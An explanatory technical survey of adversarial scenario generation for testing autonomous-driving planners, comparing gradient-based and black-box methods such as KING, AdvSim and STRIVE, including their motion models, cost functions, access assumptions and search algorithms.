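# Gradient-based and black-box adversarial attacks on trajectory-based driving planners

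## What is attacked and what the tester can see of the planner

In an adversarial attack on a driving planner, a tester takes a traffic scene, uses an optimiser to choose how one or more of the other road users move, and runs the planner in the altered scene to see whether it crashes. The term "attack" comes from computer security, but the attacker here is usually an engineer looking for faults. Such tests are useful because safety-critical interactions are rare in ordinary driving and cannot be staged safely on real roads in large numbers. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that these interactions take up less than 0.03% of driving time.

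The ego vehicle is the car that the planner under test drives. Suppose it travels in the right-hand lane at 15 metres per second, with another car a little way ahead in the left-hand lane. In the original recording the other car stays in its lane, but the tester makes it cut in ahead of the ego vehicle and brake. If the planner slows down in time, the tester makes the car cut in half a second later or brake harder. This other car is the adversarial agent, a road user whose motion an optimiser adjusts to make the ego vehicle fail. A rollout is one simulation of the scene from start to end, and a query is one use of the planner on a candidate scene in which the tester observes only the planner's output.

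The search stops when it finds a crash or the budget runs out. The tester learns nothing about the planner from a crash that no driver could avoid, such as when the other car swerves in one metre ahead of the ego vehicle and stops dead. Testers therefore want solvable scenarios, in which some feasible ego trajectory avoids the collision.

Cut-ins are a fair first example because optimisers produce them without being set up to do so. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz et al., 2022) sorted the crashes its method caused, and cut-ins were in one of the most frequent groups for both planners it attacked.

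### What goes into the planner and what comes out

A trajectory-based planner outputs a short sequence of future positions, which a controller turns into steering and throttle. The two planners in the KING experiments take an observation of the surroundings and a goal location, and return four points on the ground for the car to pass through. In the simulations of *nuPlan-R* (2025), a standard feedback controller tracks the planned trajectory. A kinematic bicycle model, a small set of differentiable equations, then computes the car's position, heading and speed from its acceleration and steering. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lists systems that output steering and throttle directly, without a trajectory.

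Many recent planners use a neural network to score every trajectory in a fixed set of candidates and take the highest-scoring one as the plan, as Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Off the Rails*. Of the four planners they studied, one chooses among 16,384 candidates, and none checks the chosen trajectory against the geometry of the scene afterwards. Rule-based planners can work in a similar way. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, built one to test their attack, STRIVE. Their planner derives candidates from the lanes on the map and takes the one that covers the most distance at a low estimated probability of collision.

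The planner's input matters more to the tester than its output. The rule-based planner of Rempe and colleagues receives the past tracks of the other vehicles, so the tester can move the cut-in car half a metre to the right by changing a few numbers. The KING experiments use two planners, AIM-BEV and TransFuser. AIM-BEV takes a bird's-eye grid of 192 by 192 cells, at five cells per metre, with separate layers for road, lanes and vehicles, so the tester moves the car by redrawing a rectangle. TransFuser takes a camera image and LiDAR data (distances that a laser scanner measures), so the tester has to produce a new image and laser scan for every moment of the rollout.

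*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) edits LiDAR data to show a car in a new position. It deletes the laser returns from the car's old position, fills in the background that the car had hidden, inserts returns for the new position, and deletes returns from whatever the car now hides. Doing the same with cameras takes far more computation. Seyam and colleagues needed about 1.4 GPU-hours to render one 5.4-second clip from six cameras, and they estimate that a single attack on the real planner would take around sixty such clips.

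In return, the tester can examine perception as well as planning. A LiDAR-based system can fail by overlooking a pedestrian, which cannot happen to a planner that receives true object positions. In one of the AdvSim scenarios, the optimiser changes the path of a bus, and the ego vehicle hits a pedestrian crossing nearby. For one of the systems that Wang and colleagues tested, the average precision of vehicle detection fell from 81.7 to 72.7 on the adversarial scenes.

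There is also evidence that perception is often not the weak part. Seyam and colleagues examined the collisions of DiffusionDrive, a camera-based planner, in a closed-loop simulator called NeuroNCAP. In 95.9% of them, the planner's own perception had detected the other vehicle. This figure ranged from 89.3% to 97.8% across the detection thresholds they tried. The result covers stationary, frontal and side encounters in one simulator, so it does not rule out the occlusion failures that Wang and colleagues set out to find. It does make it reasonable to attack the planning step on its own.

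### Open loop and closed loop

The benchmark *NuPlan* (2021) has one open-loop task and two closed-loop tasks. In open loop, the benchmark scores the planner's trajectory, but the ego vehicle never follows it. In closed loop, a controller follows the trajectory briefly, and the planner then plans again from the ego vehicle's new position. The two closed-loop tasks differ in how other vehicles behave. They either replay their recorded tracks regardless of what the ego vehicle does (non-reactive) or respond to it using their own planning model (reactive).

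In the cut-in scene, the choice between open-loop and closed-loop testing determines whether the planner can react to the other car. Wang and colleagues test in open loop. The system receives one second of LiDAR data and commits to a five-second plan, which the simulation then plays out alongside the movements of the other cars. If the adversarial agent starts to cut in two seconds later, the planner cannot brake in response and could only have anticipated the manoeuvre. Hanselmann and colleagues run closed-loop rollouts of 20 seconds in 80 steps, and their planners react to a fresh observation at each step. Their adversarial agent does not react during a rollout, because the optimiser sets its controls beforehand and changes them only between rollouts.

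An open-loop collision is weaker evidence of a fault than a closed-loop one, because the same planner might have avoided it by replanning. Rempe and colleagues attacked both a replay of the recorded human trajectory, which cannot react, and their rule-based planner, which replans five times a second. They caused collisions in 43.7% of scenarios with the replay and 27.4% with the rule-based planner, and the replay was far more prone to being cut off. The two also drive differently in other ways, so the gap does not isolate the effect of replanning.

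Open-loop and closed-loop benchmarks can also rank planners differently. In *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), learned planners did best in open loop, but a simple rule-based car-following model got the highest closed-loop scores, perhaps helped by simulated traffic that followed much the same rules. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for eight methods. The overall open-loop score ranks them in nearly the same order as closed-loop driving does (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order), with some clear reversals. For the open-loop collision measure alone, the correlation is only 0.45, which is hard to distinguish from no relation when there are only eight methods. This lower figure is the more worrying one because attackers look for collisions.

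Seyam and colleagues encountered the same problem when they retrained DiffusionDrive on adversarial scenes not aimed at any particular planner. After retraining, its collision rate fell from 1.67% to 0.63% in an open-loop test but rose from 37.5% to 38.8% in closed loop.

### Gradients and backpropagation

The cut-in car has two controls, acceleration and steering, so the optimiser must set 160 numbers over 80 time steps. This requires a method for selecting which numbers to change.

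For example, if the car brakes harder by 1 metre per second squared during one quarter-second step, it loses an extra 0.25 metres per second of speed. Four seconds later, it is about one metre closer to the ego vehicle behind it than it would have been, provided the ego vehicle carries on as before. This change in distance per unit of braking is the derivative of the distance with respect to that one control. The gradient is the list of all 160 such derivatives. It gives the direction in which to change all the controls at once and shows which matter most.

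A tester can estimate the gradient by changing one control slightly, rerunning the simulation, noting the difference, and repeating this for the other 159 controls. One step of the optimiser then takes 161 rollouts, including one of the unchanged scene as a baseline. Rempe and colleagues found that this kind of numerical estimation was about 40 times slower in closed loop and took several hours of computing for a single scenario.

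Backpropagation gets the same list from one rollout and one pass backwards through it. Write $s_t$ for the state of the cut-in car at step $t$ (position, heading, speed), $a_t$ for its controls, and $\kappa$ for the motion model, so that $s_{t+1} = \kappa(s_t, a_t)$. If a cost $C$, such as the distance to the ego vehicle, depends on the state at step $T$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial a_t} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial s_T}\,\frac{\partial s_T}{\partial s_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial s_{t+2}}{\partial s_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial a_t}.$$

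Each factor is the derivative of one small calculation. The computer starts at the cost and multiplies these factors backward through the rollout to get the derivative of the cost with respect to each control.

This works only if the tester can compute a useful derivative for every step in the chain. The tester can differentiate the bicycle model but not the graphics engine that draws TransFuser's camera images. A planner that picks the top-scoring candidate also has no useful derivative, because a small change in the scene either leaves the choice as it was or flips it. Bouzidi and colleagues solve this by replacing the pick with a weighted average of the candidates while they compute gradients. If the tester can run the planner but not see inside it, the tester gets no derivatives from it.

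The braking example assumed that the ego vehicle carries on as before. In fact, the distance between the cars depends on both the adversarial agent's motion, which the tester simulates with known equations, and the ego vehicle's reaction, which comes from the planner. A tester can differentiate the agent's motion while treating the ego vehicle's observed path as fixed, then run the planner again after each change to the agent's motion. The resulting gradient is only approximate, but computing it requires no access to the planner's internals.

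### Levels of planner access

Planner access is what the tester can get from the planner. At the lowest level, the tester has only a recorded trajectory of the ego vehicle, and the planner never runs during the search. Challenger, a method that Seyam and colleagues use as a benchmark, works at this level. It steers another vehicle close to the ego vehicle's logged path and renders the result as video. The optimiser would produce the same cut-in whichever planner the tester later tried it on.

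With pass-or-fail access, the tester can run the planner on a candidate scene and learn only whether it failed. This gives little guidance for choosing the next scene, because a miss by ten centimetres and a miss by ten metres give the same result. *DTP-Attack* (2026) presents a method that needs only this kind of feedback, but it attacks a trajectory predictor, the component that forecasts where other road users will go, rather than a planner.

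Output trajectories are much more informative. The tester can measure how close the cars came, and when, and turn this into a score that rises gradually as the cut-in gets more dangerous. In closed loop the tester may not need the plans themselves, because the distance can be computed from the path the ego vehicle drives in the simulator. An outside laboratory would have this level of access if a manufacturer supplied the planner as a sealed program. AdvSim, KING and STRIVE all need only this level of access.

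With access to gradients, the tester can also compute how the planned trajectory would shift if the other car moved slightly, and so include the ego vehicle's reaction in the chain rule. This requires the simulation to generate the planner's input in a differentiable way. Hanselmann and colleagues could compute such gradients for AIM-BEV, whose bird's-eye grid comes from a differentiable drawing routine, but not for TransFuser. In practice, anyone who can compute gradients through a planner nearly always has its weights, the learned numbers that define the network. A supplier could in principle provide gradients without releasing the weights.

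A tester with the full weights can take the planner apart, copy a piece of it, or record what passes between its components. Seyam and colleagues' method needs this access because it copies the part of the network that turns internal features into a trajectory, then attacks the copy. DERAIL, Bouzidi and colleagues' attack, assumes full knowledge of the weights and architecture, and alters the pixels of the camera images instead of the movements of other cars.

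### Two separate questions

Whether an attack's optimiser uses gradients is a separate question from whether the attack needs access to the planner's internals, though the two are easy to confuse.

| Method | What the planner takes in | What the tester takes from the planner | Does the attack use gradients? | Does it need anything from inside the planner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSim, by Wang and colleagues | LiDAR data and maps | Planned trajectories, turned into scores | No | No |
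| KING, by Hanselmann and colleagues | Bird's-eye grid, or camera and LiDAR | The ego vehicle's path in closed loop | Yes, through the motion model of the adversarial agents | No |
| STRIVE, by Rempe and colleagues | Past tracks of other vehicles | The ego vehicle's trajectory | Yes, through a learned model of traffic | No |
| Distilled surrogate, by Seyam and colleagues | Six camera views | Weights, internal features and trajectories | Yes, through a copy of part of the planner | Yes |

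AdvSim uses black-box search, which optimises from queries and scores without the planner's gradients. Two of the five search algorithms that Wang and colleagues compared estimate a gradient from those queries. KING backpropagates through the bicycle model but not through the planner. Hanselmann and colleagues also tried a variant that backpropagates through both, which would get a "yes" in both columns. STRIVE and the 2026 method by Seyam and colleagues each use a surrogate, a differentiable model that stands in for the planner during the attack. STRIVE fits its surrogate to the planner's output trajectories, while Seyam and colleagues build theirs from the planner's weights.

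None of the four uses the planner's internals without also using gradients, but an attack could do so, for example by running a random search that uses the planner's hidden candidate scores to judge how close the planner is to a bad choice.

Part of the confusion arises because this literature uses "black-box" to describe both planners and optimisers. Rempe and colleagues call their planner black-box because they have no knowledge of its internals and cannot compute gradients through it. In the same paper, they contrast their gradient-based method with earlier work that relied on "black-box optimization", where the term describes the optimiser. Hanselmann and colleagues use this second sense when they report that KING outperforms black-box optimisation, although KING uses no more information about the planner than the methods it is compared with.

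The ambiguity also appears in *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers. The survey defines white-box attacks on trajectory planners as those that use gradient-based methods with full access to the model, and black-box attacks as those that work without such access, through queries or generative models. It classifies KING as white-box, which is wrong about access, because KING attacked TransFuser without any gradient through it. It classifies STRIVE as black-box, which is right about access, but STRIVE is also gradient-based. The survey therefore puts two methods that need the same access to the planner in opposite classes, and a reader who relied on it would wrongly conclude that KING requires the planner's weights.

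Definitions from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, avoid this because they classify attacks on machine-learning systems by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of it but may be able to submit queries. Gray-box attackers fall in between. By these definitions, AdvSim, KING and STRIVE are all black-box attacks, while the distilled surrogate is at or near the white-box end.

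A manufacturer can rule out the distilled surrogate, and DERAIL in the form described here, by withholding the planner's weights. Anyone who can run the planner and observe where the car goes can still use KING and STRIVE.

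## How an adversarial car's motion is described and scored

Before an optimiser can make the other car cut in, the tester has to choose the search variables, which are the numbers the optimiser may change, and a cost function, which turns each rollout into one number to raise or lower. Gradient-based and black-box methods can share these choices. KING, by Hanselmann and colleagues, uses much the same search variables as AdvSim but a different optimiser. The search variables determine which manoeuvres the optimiser can find. If they are badly chosen, it can cause a crash by making the other car slide sideways or jump two metres between frames.

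### The bicycle model

The kinematic bicycle model replaces the two wheels on each axle with a single wheel in the middle and assumes that the tyres never slip. Its state is the position $(x, y)$ of the rear axle, the heading $\theta$ and the speed $v$. Its controls are the acceleration $a$ and the angle $\phi$ of the front wheel, and $L$ is the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. In the version that *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (2023) uses, a time step of length $\Delta t$ changes the state as follows:

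$$
\begin{aligned}
x_{t+1} &= x_t + v_t\cos\theta_t\,\Delta t\\
y_{t+1} &= y_t + v_t\sin\theta_t\,\Delta t\\
\theta_{t+1} &= \theta_t + \frac{v_t}{L}\tan\phi_t\,\Delta t\\
v_{t+1} &= v_t + a_t\,\Delta t
\end{aligned}
$$

The first two equations move the car in the direction it is pointing, so it cannot slide sideways. The third turns the car only while it is moving, and turns a longer car more slowly.

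KING uses a slightly different version, in which the reference point lies between the axles and the car travels at a small angle to its heading. The equations and code come from *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021), which fitted the parameters to cars in the CARLA driving simulator. That code clips the speed at zero so that cars cannot reverse. KING replaces the clipping with a smooth function, because clipping sets some of the gradients to zero.

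According to *Comfort by Construction* (2026), the model tracks real cars closely at the moderate lateral accelerations of everyday driving. *VIGOR-MPC* (2026) points out that the model becomes less accurate in fast or aggressive manoeuvres, when the tyres slip. This matters for adversarial testing because an optimiser searching for crashes is likely to produce violent manoeuvres.

### One degree of steering for two seconds

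Suppose the cut-in car is travelling at 15 metres per second in the left-hand lane. Its wheelbase is 3.21 metres, that of the BMW 7 Series in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026). Time steps last a quarter of a second, as in KING. The optimiser adds one degree of steering to the right at each of eight steps and leaves the speed alone. Each step then turns the car by

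$$\frac{15}{3.21}\times\tan(1^\circ)\times 0.25 \approx 0.0204\ \text{radians} \approx 1.17^\circ,$$

and moves it 3.75 metres along its current heading.

| Time | Change in heading | Sideways displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 2.3° | 0.08 m |
| 1.0 s | 4.7° | 0.46 m |
| 1.5 s | 7.0° | 1.15 m |
| 2.0 s | 9.3° | 2.14 m |

If the lane is 3.7 metres wide and the car started in the middle of it, the car's centre has now crossed the lane marking. The car is still pointing towards the ego vehicle's lane, so if the steering returns to straight, the car moves another 2.4 metres sideways over the next second.

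The eight commands are equal, but the earlier ones contribute more to the displacement. The first contributes about 0.54 metres, because the car travels on the altered heading for the seven remaining steps, while the last contributes nothing yet. Changing the early controls is therefore the most effective way for an optimiser to move the car into the other lane by a given moment.

Changing the size of the time step could also turn a glancing collision into a near miss. On an exact circular path the car would have moved 2.44 metres, which is 30 centimetres more than it moves with quarter-second steps.

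At 15 metres per second, one degree of steering produces a gentle lateral acceleration of 1.2 metres per second squared. The same BMW can turn its wheels by almost 34 degrees. At that angle, the equations would give 47 metres per second squared, which is nearly five times gravity and far beyond the grip of a road tyre. The bicycle model guarantees that the path is continuous, but the tester has to add limits to make it drivable.

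### Searching over the controls

In KING, the optimiser sets the acceleration and steering of every adversarial agent at every time step, which gives 160 variables per agent. The search starts from ordinary driving, with a rule-based driver steering each agent along a route that passes near the ego vehicle's. The optimiser then adjusts those controls. If an adversarial agent leaves the road or hits another adversarial agent, the rollout ends and the attack counts as failed.

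These rules still allow a lot of odd driving. In *Supplementary Material for KING*, Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues show cars that move into opposing lanes or change lanes for no apparent reason. Some of these cars never interact with the ego vehicle. A penalty for leaving the lane centre would reduce such driving, but they expect it would also reduce the number and variety of failures found.

They also tried describing the attack much more simply, as a shift in one car's position and heading at a single moment, one or two seconds before its closest approach to a collision. With four agents in the scene, this caused collisions in 42.5% to 61.25% of scenarios, depending on the settings, compared with 78.75% for KING. A smaller share of the collisions were solvable. However, the shifts were random, so the gap reflects the weaker search as well as the different variables.

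AdvSim, by Wang and colleagues, also searches over controls but uses the path's curvature instead of the steering angle. Curvature is one divided by the turning radius, or $\tan\phi / L$ in the equations above, so the one-degree turn has a curvature of 0.0054 per metre. The optimiser sets how fast the curvature changes, which prevents the steering from jumping between steps. It can also shift the car's starting position by up to 5 metres, its starting speed by up to 5 metres per second and its starting heading by up to 45 degrees. For $T$ time steps, this gives $2T + 4$ variables per car.

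Wang and colleagues limit acceleration to 2 metres per second squared and lateral acceleration to 3. At 15 metres per second, the lateral limit allows the example car only about 2.5 degrees of steering. As a second safeguard, they sample 200,000 trajectories for each adversarial agent and delete any that leave the road, hit another road user or collide with the ego vehicle's recorded human-driven trajectory. Whenever the optimiser proposes a trajectory, they replace it with the nearest remaining one.

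This keeps a known safe path open for the ego vehicle, but it limits the search to a finite set of options. Adding cars creates more ways to cause a crash, but it also gives the scenario more ways to fail. Against P3, one of the systems they tested, the collision rate was 32.0% with one adversarial agent, 33.5% with two and 26.9% with five. They suggest that plausible combinations become harder to find in a limited sample as cars are added. KING's success rate also fell, from 86.25% with one agent to 78.75% with four.

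The checks also allow strange behaviour. A five-metre shift in starting position can put the car in the next lane, and a car angled 45 degrees across the road can pass every check if its path is clear. One published scenario has a reversing bus.

### Moving the points of a trajectory

A tester can also change a car's recorded positions directly instead of its controls. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) attacked trajectory predictors this way in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, shifting a nearby car's recent positions so that the predictor would misjudge where the car was going next. In their three datasets, a car's history has 4, 6 or 15 points with two coordinates each, so the basic attack has only 8 to 30 variables.

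This description doesn't ensure that the points form a realistic path for a car, so the attack must
impose limits to keep it realistic. Zhang and colleagues allow no point to move more than one metre, so a car driving in the middle of its lane stays in that lane. They also require speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration to stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's average. If any value exceeds a limit, they scale down the whole shift until it complies.

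Small shifts in position have large effects on acceleration. A car's acceleration at time $t$ is approximately $(p_{t+1} - 2p_t + p_{t-1})/\Delta t^2$, where $p$ is its position and $\Delta t$ is the time step. Moving $p_t$ by 10 centimetres changes this acceleration by 0.8 metres per second squared with half-second steps, and by 3.2 with quarter-second steps. Zhang and colleagues found that their adversarial trajectories sped up and slowed down unusually often. A simple detector based on the variance of acceleration caught 88% of them, though it also flagged 27% of normal trajectories.

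Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, object that dataset statistics make poor physical limits. They point out that the nuScenes driving dataset contains accelerations above 20 metres per second squared, about twice what a top sports car can manage. This is not quite fair to Zhang and colleagues, whose three-standard-deviation rule limits forward acceleration to 2.55 metres per second squared in that dataset. But the rule gives limits of 9.9 and 1.5 in the other two datasets, and a car's physical abilities do not depend on the dataset.

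A more damaging problem is that Zhang and colleagues did not limit curvature. When Cao and colleagues reran the attack on four versions of two predictors, between 9% and 14% of the trajectories turned more sharply than a car can. Adding realistic vehicle limits, including one on curvature, eliminated the violations and most of the attack's effect. For one predictor, the average error was 1.83 metres without an attack, 2.34 with the original attack and 1.88 with the added limits. Only a tenth of the original trajectories in that test had broken the curvature limit, so the new limits must have weakened many others too, perhaps because a violation at one point shrinks the shift applied to the whole trajectory.

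AdvDO itself searches over accelerations and curvatures. It first works out which controls would have produced the recorded positions. The recording has only two positions per second, so AdvDO fills in extra points between them and adjusts the controls until the bicycle model's path passes through the recorded positions. The optimiser then alters those controls, with a penalty for straying more than about a metre from the original path. This raised the same predictor's error to 3.39 metres with no curvature violations. Five licensed drivers looked at 50 of the trajectories and judged that, on average, 2.2 of them broke traffic rules.

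The one-metre limit suits an attack on a predictor, because a predictor can fail when a car only appears to be changing lanes. The wrong forecast can still cause a crash. In 150 test scenes with the rule-based planner of Rempe and colleagues, AdvDO caused 26 collisions in open loop and 12 in closed loop. But the limit rules out the cut-in, which requires a car to move sideways by a whole lane.

### Latent variables of a traffic model

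STRIVE, the method of Rempe and colleagues, generates motion with a neural network trained on recorded traffic. The network turns a short list of numbers for each car, called latent variables, into a complete trajectory. The optimiser changes these variables, and their number does not grow with the number of time steps. The network also assigns a probability to each setting of the variables, and high-probability settings produce motion similar to the driving in its training data.

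Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a search that used the bicycle model and no learned traffic model. They fitted the resulting trajectories with their network and found that the adversarial agent's behaviour was less likely than in STRIVE's scenarios. The comparison favours STRIVE because the network used to measure likelihood also shapes STRIVE's trajectories.

Learned motion is not always sensible. Cao and colleagues reproduce a STRIVE scenario in which the adversarial car drives on the wrong side of the road to reach the ego vehicle. They consider this a basic weakness of the approach, because driving datasets contain almost no dangerous situations for a network to learn from. KING also produces cars that drive into opposing lanes, but without a learned motion model, so the problem is not limited to methods that use latent variables.

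### KING's cost

KING's optimiser minimises a sum of three terms:

$$C = \phi_{\text{ego}} + \lambda\,\phi_{\text{adv}} + \gamma\,\phi_{\text{road}}$$

The first term draws an adversarial agent towards the ego vehicle:

$$\phi_{\text{ego}} = \min_{i}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} d(s^0_t, s^i_t)$$

Here $s^0_t$ is the state of the ego vehicle at time $t$, $s^i_t$ is the state of adversarial agent $i$, and $d$ is the shortest distance between the two cars' outlines. The formula averages this distance over the rollout for each agent and keeps only the smallest average. This discourages several cars from abandoning their routes to converge on the ego vehicle.

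Average distance is an imperfect measure of danger. A car that drives alongside the ego vehicle for 20 seconds, two metres away, scores 2. A car that stays 20 metres away for most of the rollout and then crosses the ego vehicle's path, missing it by centimetres, comes much closer to a crash but scores nearly 20. The cost only guides the search, and a separate check for overlapping outlines determines whether a collision has happened.

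The second term keeps the adversarial agents from hitting each other:

$$\phi_{\text{adv}} = -\min\Big(\min_{i\neq j,\;t} d(s^i_t, s^j_t),\;\tau\Big)$$

This term uses the smallest distance between any two of the cars during the rollout. Increasing that distance beyond $\tau$, which Hanselmann and colleagues set to 1.25 metres, does not improve the score further.

The third term, $\phi_{\text{road}}$, adds up a penalty for each corner of each adversarial agent at each time step and divides the total by $T$. The penalty follows a bell curve and is large when a corner is within about half a metre of the road's edge. Its weight $\gamma$ is between 20 and 23. The weight $\lambda$ is 5 for two agents, 3 for four, and 0 for a single agent, which has no other agent to hit.

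Hanselmann and colleagues removed the penalties in turn, using four agents and a fixed computing budget:

| Terms kept | Attack success rate | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 78.75% | 2.03 |
| Ego distance and collisions between agents | 66.25% | 1.59 |
| Ego distance and road edge | 57.50% | 2.03 |
| Ego distance only | 60.00% | 1.59 |

Restricting the adversarial agents helps the attack because a crash counts only if every adversarial agent has stayed on the road and clear of the others. Without the penalties, the optimiser uses computing time on rollouts that end as failures. The road-edge penalty on its own appears to do slight harm, which Hanselmann and colleagues attribute to the time it takes to compute. However, the test has only 80 scenarios, so the difference between 57.50% and 60.00% is two scenarios, while the drop from 78.75% to 60.00% is 15.

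### AdvSim's cost

Wang and colleagues maximise their cost, and all its terms measure the ego vehicle's plan:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{human}} + \sum_t \ell^{\,t}_{\text{collision}} + \sum_t c^{\,t}_{\text{other}}$$

The first term is the distance between the planned trajectory and the one the human driver took in the recording. The second grows when the plan runs into other road users, and the third grows with lane violations, hard acceleration and jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration). No term penalizes the adversarial agent's behaviour, because the bounds and the set of sampled trajectories already limit it.

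With the first term, the optimiser can reach a high score even when the planner is driving well. The human driver was responding to the original scene, in which nobody cut in. If the planner brakes sensibly for the cut-in, its plan moves away from the recording and the score rises.

The ablation on P3 fits this concern:

| Terms kept | Collision rate | Distance from human path at 5 s |
|---|---|---|
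| Original scenes, no attack | 8.5% | 4.74 m |
| Human path only | 14.8% | 7.06 m |
| Discomfort and lane violations only | 9.0% | 5.30 m |
| Collision only | 30.6% | 5.31 m |
| Collision and human path | 32.0% | 6.63 m |
| Collision, discomfort and lane violations | 30.6% | 5.61 m |
| All three | 29.5% | 6.12 m |

The human-path term alone moved the planned trajectories furthest from the recording, but its collision rate was less than half that of the collision term alone. Collision rates for all the versions that include the collision term differed by at most 2.5 percentage points, or about ten of the 409 validation scenarios. Wang and colleagues used the collision and human-path terms together in most of their other experiments.

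They also tried minimising the closest distance between the adversarial agent and the ego vehicle, which resembles the first term of KING's cost, but this produced collisions in only 13.5% of scenarios. One likely reason is that their own collision term covers every road user in the scene. Minimising the distance between two vehicles does not reward crashes like the one in which a bus's altered path leads the ego vehicle to hit a pedestrian.

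## Black-box search over actions and trajectories

AdvSim is a good first example of black-box search because Wang and colleagues could swap its search algorithm for another without changing anything else.

### One AdvSim search, step by step

Wang and colleagues start from a six-second piece of recorded driving. A search then goes as follows:

1. The tester picks the car closest to the ego vehicle as the adversarial agent.
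2. The tester samples trajectories for that car and keeps those that pass the plausibility checks described earlier. If fewer than 100 remain, the tester tries the next closest car.
3. The search algorithm proposes a change to the car's starting state and controls.
4. The bicycle model turns the proposal into a trajectory.
5. The tester replaces this trajectory with the nearest of the surviving samples.
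6. A LiDAR simulator edits the recorded scan to show the car in its new positions.
7. The planner receives one second of LiDAR data and returns a five-second plan.
8. The cost function turns the plan into a score.
9. The tester stores the trajectory with its score and asks the search algorithm for another proposal. When the query budget runs out, the tester keeps the trajectory with the highest score.

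The planner receives only the first of the six seconds, so a deterministic planner returns the same plan for two cut-ins that differ only after that second. The optimiser can therefore cause a crash in two ways, which the score does not distinguish. It can change the planner's input so that the planner makes a bad plan, or it can leave the first second unchanged and later drive the car into the path of a plan that was reasonable when the planner made it.

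The one-second window also keeps the computation for the LiDAR step low. The ego vehicle's path is the same in every query, so the simulator can compute the background once and reuse it. In closed loop, the ego vehicle could take a different path in each rollout, and the simulator would then have to produce new scans.

AdvSim assumes that the tester has a simulator, can run the planner many times on versions of the same scene, and can compute a score from each plan. The tester also needs the map, the recorded tracks of the other road users and the human driver's path, but not access to the planner's internals.

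### How each algorithm picks the next candidate

Plain random search draws every candidate independently and keeps the best one. Because earlier scores don't guide later draws, the hundredth cut-in it tries is no more likely to score well than the first.

SimBA changes the current best guess a little at a time. Wang and colleagues list their version as "random search", but they follow and cite SimBA. They rescale each search variable to run from −1 to 1 and change one variable by 0.25 in each iteration. They limit acceleration to 2 metres per second squared in either direction, so one iteration might make the cut-in car brake harder by 0.5 metres per second squared at a single time step. If the score rises, the algorithm keeps the change, and otherwise it makes the opposite change. They run 100 iterations.

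A genetic algorithm works with a population of candidates. Wang and colleagues use 32 candidates and 50 generations, or 1,600 queries. In each generation, the algorithm keeps the best candidate unchanged and builds new ones from earlier candidates, choosing high-scoring ones more often. It then mutates some of the new candidates at random. The mutation probability starts at 0.5 and shrinks by a tenth whenever progress stalls, down to a minimum of 0.1.

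CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that Hanselmann and colleagues compared with KING, samples candidates from a multivariate normal distribution. After each batch, it moves the mean towards the best candidates and stretches the distribution along the directions that produced them. If the most dangerous cut-ins combine early steering with late braking, later candidates will tend to combine them too. Learning these combinations takes a lot of data. With four adversarial agents, KING's search has 640 variables, so a full covariance matrix has 205,120 separate parameters, and the budget in those experiments allowed fewer than 120 iterations.

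Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the scores so far. For any untried candidate $\delta$, the model gives an expected score $\mu(\delta)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(\delta)$. The algorithm then queries the candidate with the highest value of

$$\mu(\delta) + \beta\,\sigma(\delta).$$

Wang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 3. Suppose the model predicts a score of 5 with an uncertainty of 0.5 for one cut-in, and a score of 4 with an uncertainty of 1.5 for another. Adding $\beta$ times the uncertainty to each score gives 6.5 and 8.5, so the algorithm tries the second cut-in because it might turn out much better than predicted. The model predicts only the score, not the planner's trajectory, so it is not a substitute for the planner.

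Bayesian optimisation suits AdvSim because each query takes about three seconds of GPU time. Its 75 queries, 20 of which only give the model initial data, take under four minutes per scenario, while the genetic algorithm's 1,600 queries take 80 minutes. Bayesian optimisation also caused the most collisions of the five algorithms that Wang and colleagues compared.

### Estimating a gradient from queries

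The earlier method of changing one control at a time is a one-sided finite difference. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the score and $e_j$ for a change to variable $j$ alone, the estimate is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \delta_j} \approx \frac{\mathcal{L}(\delta + h\,e_j) - \mathcal{L}(\delta)}{h},$$

where $h$ is a small step.

Estimating gradients by finite differences is impractical in KING's setting. Four agents with two controls each over 80 time steps give 640 variables, so a single gradient takes 641 rollouts, including one of the unchanged scene. In KING's experiments, one iteration of random search with four agents takes 1.48 seconds. At that rate, the 641 rollouts needed for one optimisation step would take about 16 minutes. The experiments allow three minutes per scenario, enough for about 120 rollouts. Running the rollouts in parallel would shorten the wait but would not reduce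 the amount of computing.

Natural evolution strategies (NES) use fewer queries by changing all the variables at once in random directions. A common form of the estimate is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\mathcal{L}(\delta + \sigma u_i) - \mathcal{L}(\delta - \sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i,$$

where each $u_i$ is a list of random numbers from a standard bell curve and $\sigma$ here is the size of the probe. If the score is higher in direction $u_i$ than in the opposite direction, the estimate shifts towards $u_i$. Wang and colleagues use 10 samples per step, a probe size of 0.5 and 20 steps. Their total of 400 queries fits this paired version, with 20 queries per step.

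The estimate is noisy when there are many variables. Suppose the score is roughly linear near the current scene. With 10 random directions and 640 variables, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about $\sqrt{10/651} \approx 0.12$, so a step along the estimate raises the score about an eighth as much as a step of the same length along the true gradient. This is still a larger gain per rollout than an exact step, which takes 641 rollouts, but the optimiser needs many such steps and is limited to about 120 rollouts.

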